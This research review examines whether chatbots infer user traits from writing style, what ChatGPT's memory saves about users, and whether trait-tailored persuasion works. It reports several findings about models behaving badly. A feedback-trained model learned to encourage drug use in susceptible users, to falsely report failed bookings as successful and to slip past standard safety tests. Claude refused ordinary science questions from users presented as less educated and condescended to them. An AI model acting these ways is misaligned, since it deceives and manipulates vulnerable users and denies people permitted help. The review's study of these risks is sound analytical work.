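Research on stress comes closer to the test needed. Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, trained programs to detect whether a social media post expresses stress, then tested them on altered versions of the posts. One version kept only function words, another kept only content words, and a third kept only grammatical categories, such as "noun" or "verb". A control version shuffled those categories.

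The table shows results for a program that uses 154 measures of style, including sentence rhythm, punctuation, types of negation and counts of LIWC-like word categories. The scores are F1 averaged over stressed and unstressed posts, and people labelled both sets. Giving every post the more common label would score .340 on the Reddit posts and .398 on the tweets.

| Version of the text | 715 Reddit posts | 2,863 tweets |
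|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | .739 | .701 |
| Function words only | .736 | .603 |
| Content words only | .724 | .652 |
| Grammatical categories only | .734 | .666 |
| Shuffled grammatical categories | .742 | .621 |

On the Reddit posts, function words alone gave almost the same score as the full text. Hassan takes results like these as a sign that the program doesn't depend mainly on vocabulary. But content words alone did nearly as well, and so did the shuffled control, which was supposed to do badly. Because all the versions scored about the same, the test can't show which words matter. The versions may all preserve some other clue, such as post length or punctuation. Hassan acknowledges that shuffling leaves the mix of grammatical categories intact.

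The versions differ more clearly on the tweets. With function words alone, the program kept about two-thirds of its advantage over always choosing the more common label, compared with more than four-fifths with content words alone. After Hassan added six more measures, mostly grammatical, the program scored higher with function words alone (.665) than with content words alone (.625), so the ranking depends on which measures the program uses.

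Whether a model reads function words or subject matter also depends on how the data were labelled. Hassan combined the style measures with 500 short letter sequences, which mostly reflect vocabulary. The score fell by .072 on posts labelled by people but rose by .020 on posts labelled automatically. One automatic method labelled every post as distressed if its writer had ever mentioned a mental health diagnosis. A program can score well on such labels, as on those based on membership of a depression forum, by recognising the topic.

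These results show what a simple program can detect from function words, but not what a chatbot relies on. Hassan's main classifiers are linear models, which multiply each measure by a fixed weight and add up the results. Hassan also tested a language model, LLaMA-3, but only on unaltered text. It identified 98% of the stressed Reddit posts but only 20% of the tweets that had been automatically labelled as positive. Hassan suggests that it was responding to stress vocabulary. It may instead have judged many of those tweets correctly, since people with a diagnosis also write about everyday things.

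Neither Hassan nor Harbison and Goel tested a language model on function words alone. A natural benchmark for such a test is the correlation of about .11 between nine LIWC function-word categories, taken together, and self-rated personality. A model that scored well above .11 on the same kind of text, with every content word masked, would have to be using information the category counts omit, such as word order. If it scored near zero, its results on full text would have to come mostly from content words, or from function words that are informative only alongside content words.

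### When an AI rewrites the text

The opposite test keeps the subject matter and changes the style. Many people do something similar when they ask a chatbot to polish an email. A customer might type "I was kind of wondering if maybe my order got lost?" and the chatbot might change it to "Could you please confirm the status of my order?" The request is much the same, but the "I" and the hesitation are gone.

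In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 880,000 texts. They first measured how much the complexity of writing varied between writers, using features such as the variety of words and the distance between grammatically related words. This variation declined in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, and the decline in the abstracts began before the release.

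Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all human-written and published before ChatGPT existed. The rewrites usually varied less in complexity than the originals, with significant reductions in variation of 21–50% across datasets and models. Meaning changed little, at least by a standard automatic measure of similarity. The rewrites also contained far fewer pronouns, swear words and conversational words such as "yeah", and more words for positive emotions.

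The team then trained classifiers on original texts and applied them to both the originals and the rewrites to see whether they could still infer the writers' traits. The last column of the table shows how much of each classifier's advantage over random guessing disappeared on the rewrites.

| Trait | Originals (F1) | AI rewrites (F1) | Random guessing (F1) | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
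| Personality | .658 | .602 | .514 | 39% |
| Gender | .694 | .623 | .495 | 36% |
| Political party | .664 | .591 | .490 | 42% |
| Empathy | .657 | .603 | .541 | 47% |
| Moral values | .640 | .578 | .521 | 52% |
| Age group | .351 | .260 | .244 | 85% |

The personality classifiers lost about six points, a large share of the roughly 14 they could have lost. The results for gender, party and age come from speeches by members of the US Congress, who are unlike most people asking a chatbot for help.

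An earlier paper, *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024), reported the same average drop but concluded more mildly that AI rewriting slightly reduces what a text reveals and that significant declines are infrequent. The two papers share much of their data, so neither confirms the other. They differ mainly in how they analyse the results. The earlier paper tested each classifier separately under a strict standard for significance, and only 31% of the classifiers for gender and 25% of those for empathy got significantly worse. The later paper emphasises the average over thousands of runs, which makes even a small change statistically significant.

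Both conclusions fit the figures. The loss is real on average, but partial, and it varies between classifiers. The loss may also be slightly exaggerated, because the 2024 analysis kept only classifiers that had beaten random guessing on the originals. Some had done so partly by luck, which wouldn't fully carry over to the rewrites.

### What happens to "I"

In *Secret Keepers*, the link between "I" and neuroticism usually survived when language models rewrote essays, so rewriting did not consistently erase the signal in function words. The correlation was .15 in the original essays. Three models each rewrote them under two instructions, and the correlation stayed between .12 and .16 in five of the six versions. It fell to −.02 when Gemini rephrased the text. Negative emotion words kept their link with neuroticism in all six versions, but the link between openness and long words, .09 in the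 originals, mostly faded.

Some of the links that the later paper describes as "washed away" had hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from .064 to .055, which put it just below the threshold for statistical significance.

A correlation can also persist when the words become much rarer. Suppose polishing halves everyone's use of "I", so that one customer goes from 8% to 4% and another from 5% to 2.5%. The first still uses "I" more than the second, and the correlation with neuroticism stays the same. But a program that flags everyone above 4.5% would have flagged both customers before and would now flag neither.

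The classifiers had learned from unpolished text, so some of the drop in accuracy on the rewrites may come from a change in how often "I" appears, rather than from lost information. A company that trained its classifier on AI-polished messages might recover some of that accuracy, though neither paper tested this.

When an AI rewrote the texts, classifiers that used OpenAI's numerical summaries of each text lost less accuracy than classifiers that used word frequencies. The summaries changed little after rewriting, so the researchers could use them to check that the meaning had stayed the same. Classifiers that used the summaries may therefore have relied more on what people wrote about than on how they wrote it. This is only indirect evidence, because the summaries also reflect some style.

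### Drafting with AI

Polishing messages with AI before sending them to a shop gives a customer limited protection. It removes some stylistic clues but leaves the subject matter, so a message about a coat for a funeral still mentions the funeral. In *Secret Keepers*, asking the AI to improve syntax and grammar reduced the classifiers' accuracy less than asking it to rephrase the text. Rewriting also reduced accuracy less when the researchers combined all of a person's essays than when they treated each essay separately, so polishing may offer less protection to someone with a long message history.

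AI rewriting can also bias a profile. Sourati and colleagues found that classifiers judged the writers of AI-rewritten texts to be open, agreeable and introverted more often than the writers' own scores warranted, and also more often judged them to be older, male and low in empathy. A shop that profiled customers from such texts would partly be measuring the AI's writing style. But rewriting could make profiles fairer for some people. A Russian speaker who leaves out "the" would no longer seem less open to ideas if the AI added the missing articles.

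The rewriting models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may preserve either more or less of a person's style. In either case, polishing protects the customer only from the shop, because the chatbot that does the polishing receives the original draft, including every "I" and "maybe".

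## Whether chatbots profile and adapt to users without being asked

A shop's chatbot could do several things with a hesitant message full of "I". It could store a profile, such as a note that the customer is anxious. It could represent the trait internally, meaning its calculations would differ consistently between anxious and calm writers. It could also change its reply, such as by warning that only two coats are left. These don't have to happen together. For example, the chatbot could store a note that never affects a reply, or change its reply without storing anything.

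To study what chatbots store about users, researchers have used chat histories that some users donated, including the stored information. They test whether a model changes its replies by sending it the same request from different people, usually invented ones. Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can also check whether it represents a user's traits, by training a small program called a probe to read a trait from those calculations.

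### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

ChatGPT's memory feature saves statements about the user and supplies them to later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the saved memories of 80 regular users, most of them in Europe and the United States. European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and the participants had requested theirs and donated it.

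The histories contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people. To see whether the user had asked for each one, the team searched the message just before it for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that". Only 84 memories (4%) followed such a request, and ChatGPT saved the rest without one.

The team lists only English search words, while 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so it may have missed some requests. But a second audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), also searched for phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. It found nearly the same share of unrequested memories, 95%.

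Dash and colleagues then used GPT-4o to look for psychological content, which it found in 52% of the memories. The table breaks this content down by category. The shares add up to more than 100% because one memory can belong to several categories.

| Category | Share of psychological memories | What a memory might record |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | 73% | A preference, wish or goal |
| Intentions | 16% | A plan to work on self-control |
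| Emotions | 14% | Loneliness despite having friends |
| Beliefs | 11% | A value or a view of oneself |
| Knowledge | 7% | Having learned what a project chart is |
| Perceptions | 7% | Finding that a drug slows one down |
| Non-literal meaning | 2% | A joke about one's own hair |

In the study, "psychological" covers a lot of ordinary material. For example, a note that a customer wants a warmer coat would count as a desire. The categories include no personality traits, so the study can't show how often ChatGPT recorded that someone was neurotic or agreeable. One of the more trait-like examples is a note that a user fears failure, particularly in career decisions.

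GPT-4o also rated how well each memory followed from the person's messages in that conversation and from earlier memories. It judged that 77% repeated or paraphrased this material, 14% followed logically from it, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Some of the apparently unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o couldn't access. Even the inferences were mostly about subject matter. For example, when someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

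If ChatGPT inferred a trait only from someone's pronouns, nothing the person had stated would support it, so the memory would probably be among the 9% with weak or no support. Dash and colleagues don't report any memory of that kind. Their abstract gives a higher figure for faithful memories, 84%, but this is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the current conversation or in the person's earlier memories. The share was 63% when only the person's messages in the conversation were counted. Almost any long text contains "the", "to" and "is", so function words alone produce considerable overlap.

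### Passing symptoms and lasting conditions

Zaman and Hoque studied ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found 7,051 memories from 766 people. The histories appear to be the same donated ones from which Llama 3.3 inferred people's gender and country.

The main concern is that chatbot memory saves what people say without recording when it applied. For example, someone asks about a cough they have had this week, and ChatGPT saves a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", which still describes the cough as current months later.

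Zaman and Hoque support this with examples whose details they altered for privacy, but they don't measure how often it happens. Their counts give little support to the further claim that memory preferentially keeps the most sensitive material. About 3.6% of the memories received a high or extreme privacy-risk score, the same share as for whole conversations. Symptoms were the main disclosure in 16% of the health-related conversations but only 4% of the health-related memories.

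Their 41% figure for health information in memory also looks too high. Llama 3.3 gave 5,760 of the 7,051 memories the lowest risk score, which the scoring rules reserve for text without personal health data. By that standard, at most 1,291 memories (18%) contained any.

Even the lower figure seems inconsistent with what OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has told users. In February 2024, the company said it had steered ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", as quoted in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). OpenAI makes a similar promise on a help page. Yet Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants.

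Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* covers 12,112 memories from 766 people and reports that 99.4% were saved without the user asking. These seem to be the same people Zaman and Hoque studied, so the two papers' counts don't independently confirm each other. Around 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Others listed drugs with their doses. One recorded a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder, which is close to a personality assessment, but the user had supplied it.

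### The 2026 redesign

These audits describe a system that is no longer ChatGPT's default. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the original saved memories, launched in 2024, depended on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In 2025 the company added "dreaming", a background process that writes memories from past chats. The 2026 version bases the whole memory feature on this process. It also updates old entries, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one, and this might reduce the problem of the lasting cough.

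OpenAI illustrates ChatGPT's memory feature with a request for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the usual sights. With memory, it builds the trip around wildlife photography, requires strong air conditioning and plays down crowded food halls because the user dislikes cramped seating. The user mentioned none of this in the request. Stored notes therefore change replies, and a note that someone worries about money could likewise affect a chat about coats. However, OpenAI designed the feature to do this, so it isn't unprompted adaptation.

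A process that looks across many conversations could in principle detect a pattern that no single message reveals, such as a year of hesitant wording. OpenAI's examples all concern facts and preferences, and its description doesn't mention inferring traits from style. Checking for this has become harder because users now see a summary, which may omit details that are "less relevant" or "unsuitable for the summary", according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (as of October 2026). The same page warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. Zaman and Hoque add that, as far as they can tell, exported histories no longer include the memories, which would prevent researchers from repeating either audit on the new system.

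### The same question from different people

Researchers can ask a model the same question while changing only who is asking, to test whether it treats people differently without being told to. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short self-introduction before multiple-choice questions: 1,000 on school science and 817 that test for common misconceptions. They gave these to GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B.

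In one version, the introductions varied in education and country, but hobbies and other details stayed the same within each country. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Introduction | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
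| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 answered everyone about equally well. Claude's accuracy was 25 percentage points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one. Llama scored 21 points lower for a highly educated American than with no introduction, so the mere presence of an introduction seems to have hurt its accuracy. On the misconception questions, however, its scores rose with every one of these introductions. It is therefore safer to compare introductions with one another than with no introduction.

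A name alone could also make a small difference. The team took real self-descriptions by doctoral students, changed the identifying details and made a male and a female version of each that differed only in the name. On the misconception questions, Claude averaged 79.5% with the male versions and 77.4% with the female versions.

Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without an introduction. It would not tell a Russian villager which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but it answered "nuclear" when there was no introduction. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users, compared with under 1% of those to highly educated users.

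The models treated these people differently without being instructed to. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The models may have absorbed prejudice from their training text, and the people who rate answers during training may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. That preference would reward a model for giving less accurate answers to users who seem to know less.

The experiment doesn't show that the models responded to writing style, because the less educated users say in their introductions that they had little schooling. Most people don't describe their background before asking about something like the water cycle. A language model wrote many of the introductions, and the researchers acknowledge that the introductions exaggerate stereotypes. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

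### Copying the user's English, and the user's opinions

Some of Claude's answers in the same experiment look like style matching, in which a chatbot takes on features of the user's writing. One invented user, Alexei, writes that he comes "from small village in Russia", without the article "a". Claude answered one of his questions with "Bar graph is right answer", leaving out "the". If Claude was copying him, Alexei's use of function words changed Claude's.

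But Claude may have been acting out a stereotype instead. In other replies to less educated foreigners, it wrote "tink" and "da", which don't appear in Alexei's introduction, and talked about life "in my village" as though it lived there. One reply began "Well shucks", like a caricature of a rural American. The researchers printed these replies as examples of condescension, so the replies don't show how common imitation is. A study of style matching would have to count articles and pronouns in ordinary replies and check whether their frequency rises and falls with the user's.

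Chatbots also adapt to what users believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite earlier research in which models repeated users' political beliefs and endorsed misconceptions when users seemed less educated. A model doesn't need to analyse pronouns to do this, because people usually reveal their opinions in their questions, as in "Why do politicians keep ignoring this obvious problem?"

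### What approval can teach a model

Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A company can use these ratings to train the model to give replies that users are more likely to approve of. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users approve of replies that harm them.

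Suppose a shop's chatbot is trained on approval ratings from 1,000 customers. Twenty are susceptible to pressure and approve only when the chatbot urges them to buy, while the other 980 approve only of honest advice. The chatbot would get 980 approvals by giving everyone honest advice and 20 by pressuring everyone. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can get all 1,000, so the training rewards it for treating them differently even if nobody asks it to.

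The researchers ran this process with language models playing the users. In one setting, these simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as drug use and said they wanted to continue. Susceptible users approved of encouragement, and the rest approved of responsible advice. The chatbot, an already safety-trained Llama-3-8B, repeatedly wrote replies and trained on the users' ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage them and to give the others responsible advice. In other settings, it learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, and to agree even more strongly with users' political views, which it had often agreed with from the start.

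The difference between the groups was easy to see. Another model had written the users' background stories, with instructions to make susceptible users sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others sound independent. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the stories didn't call anyone gullible, but they didn't test whether a faint difference in wording would be enough to produce it.

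The coat example suggests that it usually wouldn't. If every thumbs-up counts equally, pressure pays only on customers who are more likely than not to be susceptible. At the start, the odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A clue in the message would therefore have to be 49 times as common among susceptible customers as among the rest. Suppose that susceptible customers use "I" more by 0.44 standard deviations, the gap Tølbøll found between depressed and healthy people, and that both groups follow bell curves of the same width. For a customer x standard deviations above the average of the non-susceptible group, the clue is stronger by a factor of

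exp(0.44x − 0.44²/2)

For a customer two standard deviations above the average (x = 2), the factor is 2.2, which raises the chance that the customer is susceptible from 2% to about 4%. A factor of 49 would require a customer nine standard deviations above the average, and no customers score that high.

The answer changes if successes and failures have different values. If a sale to a susceptible customer were worth twenty times what the shop loses by annoying someone else, a factor of 2.5 would be enough, and customers about 2.3 standard deviations above the average would meet it. Training on profit could therefore teach a model to use a weak clue that training on approval would teach it to ignore. In either case, combining "I" with the rest of the message would give the model a stronger clue.

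Ordinary tests often miss such behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the test questions didn't resemble messages from susceptible users. Adding safety examples to the training hardly helped, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling instead. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

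All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues argue that the training method matters less than the flawed ratings. They point to concurrent research by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. That research is evidence of the general danger, but not that models single out a vulnerable minority of users.

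### Guessing a hidden persona

To treat susceptible people differently, a model first has to recognise them. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this while trying to persuade someone. A language model plays a client with a detailed persona, including occupation, education, personality and way of speaking, which the persuader can't see. For the debates, the team based the personas on real users of the Reddit forum that *Winning Arguments* analyzed, drawing partly on the users' LIWC results.

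In some runs, the team had a second model infer the persona from the conversation and pass its guess to the persuader. The table shows results from debates where DeepSeek-v3.2 was the persuader. Similarity measures how closely the persona the persuader received matched the true one, on a scale up to 100. The effect is a language model's rating, out of 9, of how far the client's view shifted.

| Persona given to the persuader | Similarity | Effect |
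|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.81 |
| A deliberately unrelated one | 47 | 5.17 |
| Inferred by DeepSeek-v3.2 | 49 | 5.64 |
| Inferred by a small model trained for the task | 52 | 5.70 |
| The true one | 100 | 5.87 |

A similarity of 49 is only two points above the score of a persona chosen to be as wrong as possible. Even a wrong persona scores 47 because the measure compares the meaning of short descriptions, and descriptions of quite different people still have a lot in common. On this scale, the models learned very little about the client. On a separate set of debates, five models scored between 45 and 55, with GPT-5-mini at 49.

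Yet the inferred personas produced most of the improvement that the true one did. The models may have inferred the few details that mattered for the argument, such as a client's taste for practical reasons, and missed the rest. Han and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. But a wrong persona also produced a third of the improvement in the debates, so part of the gain may come from giving the persuader any persona at all. For everyday requests, however, such as asking for a lift to the airport, a wrong persona made this persuader slightly less effective.

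In the printed examples, the persuaders relied on the content words in what clients said. One client mentioned being a "lab tech", and the persuader drew a distinction that would suit a scientific mind. Another complained that protests block traffic, and the persuader switched from arguing about principles to arguing about practical effects.

The scores also depend heavily on one model, DeepSeek-v3.2, which wrote or refined the personas, played the clients, judged the conversations and, in the table, was also the persuader. In a check with five human volunteers and 50 conversations, scores for the human clients correlated between .45 and .50 with scores for simulated clients with the same personas, so the benchmark is a rough guide to how real people would react.

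### Heart rates the model was not told to use

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) separated having information about a user from acting on it. They used two signals that people can't easily hide, heart rate and pupil width, which a virtual-reality headset measured during conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo.

In a preliminary test, five people supplied 63 remarks from moments when their heart rate was raised, and said what emotion they had felt. GPT-4 Turbo answered each remark under four conditions. Four researchers, who didn't know which condition a reply came from, each judged whether it adapted to the person's emotion, giving 252 judgements per condition.

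| What the model received with the remark | Judgements that saw adaptation |
|---|---|
| Body signals and an instruction to use them | 251 (99.6%) |
| The instruction only | 38 (15.1%) |
| Body signals only | 7 (2.8%) |
| Neither | 18 (7.1%) |

The judges saw adaptation even less often when the model had the signals alone than when it had neither, so the model evidently didn't start using them just because it had them. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that a chatbot will adapt to any clue it receives about a user.

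But it may not carry over to function words. A figure for how much someone's pupil width varied means little without an explanation, whereas language models train on words and respond to them all the time. The "neither" row is closer to the shop's situation, because the model still had the words of someone feeling an emotion. The judges saw the model adapt to that emotion in only 7% of cases. However, they were looking for adaptation they could recognise in a single short reply, so they would have missed a slight change in tone across thousands of replies.

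The main experiment tested whether hidden sensing made the chatbot more persuasive. Twenty-four people each had four conversations in which the chatbot argued against their opinion on a subject such as education or the cost of living. The chatbot received their body signals in only two of the conversations. The participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Across all the conversations with a clear direction, people also moved towards the chatbot's position more often with sensing (25 of 47, or 53%) than without (12 of 46, or 26%). The average extra shift with sensing was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, but plausible values range from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be close to zero.

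After the participants learned about the sensing, the gap in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be chance. The effect on opinions did not clearly change. This stage always came second, so its order in the session could also explain the drop in ratings. One participant who knew about the signals still couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with them.

Twenty-four people from one university are too few for a precise estimate, and each conversation was about a different topic. A more basic problem is that the sensing always came with an instruction to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt, and the instruction alone might have improved the arguments. With sensing, the chatbot made more statements and asked fewer questions (68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without), but it might have done that even with somebody else's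 heart rate. Giving some participants' chatbots the same instruction with another person's heart rate would show whether the participant's own data made a difference.

### Whether function words trigger a change

None of these experiments tests whether function words alone change a chatbot's reply. Poole-Dayan and colleagues varied style together with stated facts, Williams and colleagues varied whole life stories, and Wei and colleagues varied signals from the body. Garimella proposes giving a chatbot different invented memories and asking it the same questions, which would test the effect of stored memories but not of wording.

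A direct test would use pairs of messages that make the same request. One customer writes, "I think I need my coat by Friday, but I'm not sure it's coming." Another writes, "The coat is needed by Friday, but it's not certain to come." The content is nearly the same, but only the first message uses first-person pronouns. Researchers would send each message to the assistant many times, because a model's replies to the same message vary, and would use a new chat with memory switched off each time. They would then count how often each version leads to a line such as "only two left".

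Detecting a small effect would take many replies. If the assistant added a reassuring line to 10% of its replies to the impersonal message and 13% of its replies to the personal one, an experiment would need about 1,800 replies to each message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A program could easily collect that many. The message pairs would need careful writing because "I think" also expresses doubt, and an assistant that reassures a doubtful customer may be responding to that doubt rather than to a trait inferred from the wording.

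## Whether messages matched to inferred traits persuade better

Estimates of how well tailoring works depend partly on what researchers compare it with. Some experiments compare a matched message with a mismatched one, such as an advert for extraverts shown to introverts. This tends to overstate the benefit of tailoring, because any harm from the mismatch counts as a benefit of the match. Other experiments use a generic message, which is a more realistic comparison because a shop that doesn't profile its customers sends them all the same message.

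The results also depend on how the researchers measured people's traits. A questionnaire is usually much more accurate than an inference from someone's writing or clicks, so a message that persuades people when matched to their questionnaire results may have little effect when matched to a program's guesses.

### Adverts for introverts and extraverts

The best-known field test is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook didn't let advertisers select users by personality, but it did let them select users by what they had "liked". The researchers used a database of people's Likes and questionnaire scores to pick Likes typical of each end of a trait, such as "Stargate" for introversion and "Making People Laugh" for extraversion. They therefore inferred each person's trait from a single Like.

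In the first experiment, a British beauty retailer advertised to women in two styles, one meant for introverts and one for extraverts, and showed both styles to both audiences. The second experiment used the same design for a crossword app, with adverts meant for people high or low in openness. The table shows purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached.

| Audience | Matching advert | Mismatched advert |
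|---|---|---|
| Introverted women (beauty products) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted women (beauty products) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Less open people (crossword app) | 956 | 415 |
| More open people (crossword app) | 478 | 537 |

Women who saw a beauty advert matched to their inferred introversion or extraversion were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one, although they clicked no more often. The ratio is based on 390 purchases among 3.1 million women, with about 15 purchases per 100,000 women for matched adverts and 10 for mismatched ones. Most of the difference came from introverts. The difference among extraverts is small enough to be due to chance.

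Adverts for the crossword app that were matched to people's openness produced 1.31 times as many installs as mismatched ones, but the whole gain came from less open people. More open people installed the app slightly more often after seeing the mismatched advert, though the difference wasn't significant.

A third experiment promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who as a group were rather introverted. The company's usual advert began "Ready? FIRE!", while the tailored one suggested a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The tailored advert got 15% more installs. Of the three experiments, only this one compared tailoring with a company's ordinary message, and its effect on sales or installs was the smallest. No extraverted audience saw the two adverts, so the gentler one may have done better because it was better written, though the researchers report additional evidence that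 this isn't the whole explanation.

### Facebook's part in the result

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook, not the researchers, had chosen who saw each advert. An advertiser names an audience, but the platform's algorithm then looks for the people within it who are most likely to respond to that advert. Two adverts aimed at introverted women could therefore reach different groups of introverted women. If the women who saw the quiet advert had more money or were more interested in make-up, they would buy more regardless of its wording.

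Showing both adverts to both audiences controls for one advert being better overall and for one audience being keener to buy. But it can't rule out that the algorithm found good customers for an advert in one audience and poor ones in the other. The effect remained after adjusting for age, so age differences alone don't explain it.

Matz and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Eckles et al* that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but argued that they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. Sharp and colleagues argued that the findings refuted psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected this criticism in *Reply to Sharp et al*.

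Later research supports the general worry. *The A-B Test Deception* shows how a platform's targeting can show each advert to a different mix of users, so a test with random assignment no longer compares similar groups. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), which draws on this work, explains that a company can keep using these tests if it only wants to know which advert will sell best on the same platform with the same settings, but a researcher can't rely on them to find out whether the wording caused the sales. The Facebook results may therefore be useful to the shop even if they reveal little about psychology.

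### Messages written by AI

Tailoring used to require writing a separate advert for every type of person, and language models have removed most of that work. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which messages that ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles did better than untailored messages. The profiles came from questionnaires.

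In one of those studies, 471 people compared pairs of phone adverts written for opposite ends of a trait. Preference for the advert aimed at extraverts was 0.29 standard deviations stronger among people one standard deviation higher in extraversion. The equivalent difference was 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and zero for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the adverts to suit particular personalities didn't significantly change these differences.

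In the most realistic study, ChatGPT wrote adverts for 297 people based on each person's most pronounced trait, as measured by questionnaires they had filled in months earlier. Participants rated the tailored advert for a weekend in Rome 0.16 standard deviations higher than a generic one and said they would spend $58 more on the trip. For a pair of trainers, neither difference was significant. Across the whole project, 20 of 33 tests showed a significant advantage for matching, but they measured ratings and hypothetical spending rather than actual purchases.

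The researchers left neuroticism out of the phone adverts and the individual ones. They reasoned that a calm, reassuring message would appeal to anxious and stable people alike. If they are right, neuroticism, the trait most closely linked to using "I", is one of the hardest to exploit by matching, at least with reassuring messages. An urgent message, such as a warning that only two coats are left, might work differently.

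Simchon and colleagues (2024) also found an advantage for political adverts matched to people's openness, which they measured with a questionnaire. Related experiments in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used real political adverts that had run on Facebook in the United Kingdom. A language model estimated how strongly each advert's text would appeal to open people, but didn't infer people's traits. In a pilot with 565 participants, a pop-up warning about targeting didn't significantly reduce the targeted adverts' persuasiveness.

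Other experiments found little or no gain. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) among studies in which personalised AI messages had no advantage. Argyle (2025) reports that four kinds of persuasive AI all changed political attitudes, but that microtargeting wasn't much more persuasive than a single generic message.

In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), as Meguellati and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 was given demographic details about the people it debated and was more persuasive than human opponents in roughly two-thirds of cases. This result compares a personalised AI with humans, so it doesn't show how much the personal details helped. Measuring that would require comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The details were also facts about people's lives, such as their age and politics, rather than inferences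 about their personality.

Comparisons between AI and human persuaders are a poor guide to whether tailoring works. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies and found AI and humans about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Only one of the 12 estimates, from Salvi and colleagues, involved personalised messages.

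Meguellati and colleagues' own first experiment has a similar limit. They asked 400 people to judge adverts written for open or neurotic readers, whom they identified with a questionnaire. People preferred the AI's advert 51.1% of the time and the human expert's 48.9%, effectively a tie. Both adverts were matched to a trait, so the result shows that AI can write matched adverts as well as an expert, but it doesn't show whether matching makes adverts more persuasive.

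The second experiment, with 800 people, used adverts based on general principles of persuasion instead of personality: authority, consensus, reasoning and scarcity. Here, people chose the AI's adverts 59.1% of the time. An assistant can write an appeal to scarcity, such as "Only two left", without knowing anything about the reader.

### Personal data compared with plain facts

A chatbot can also argue back and forth, which gives it more chances to use information about the person. In the largest study of this, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues and measured their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Some of the models received personal information that participants had supplied themselves. Depending on the method, this could include their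 initial opinion and reasons for it, and details such as age, gender and party.

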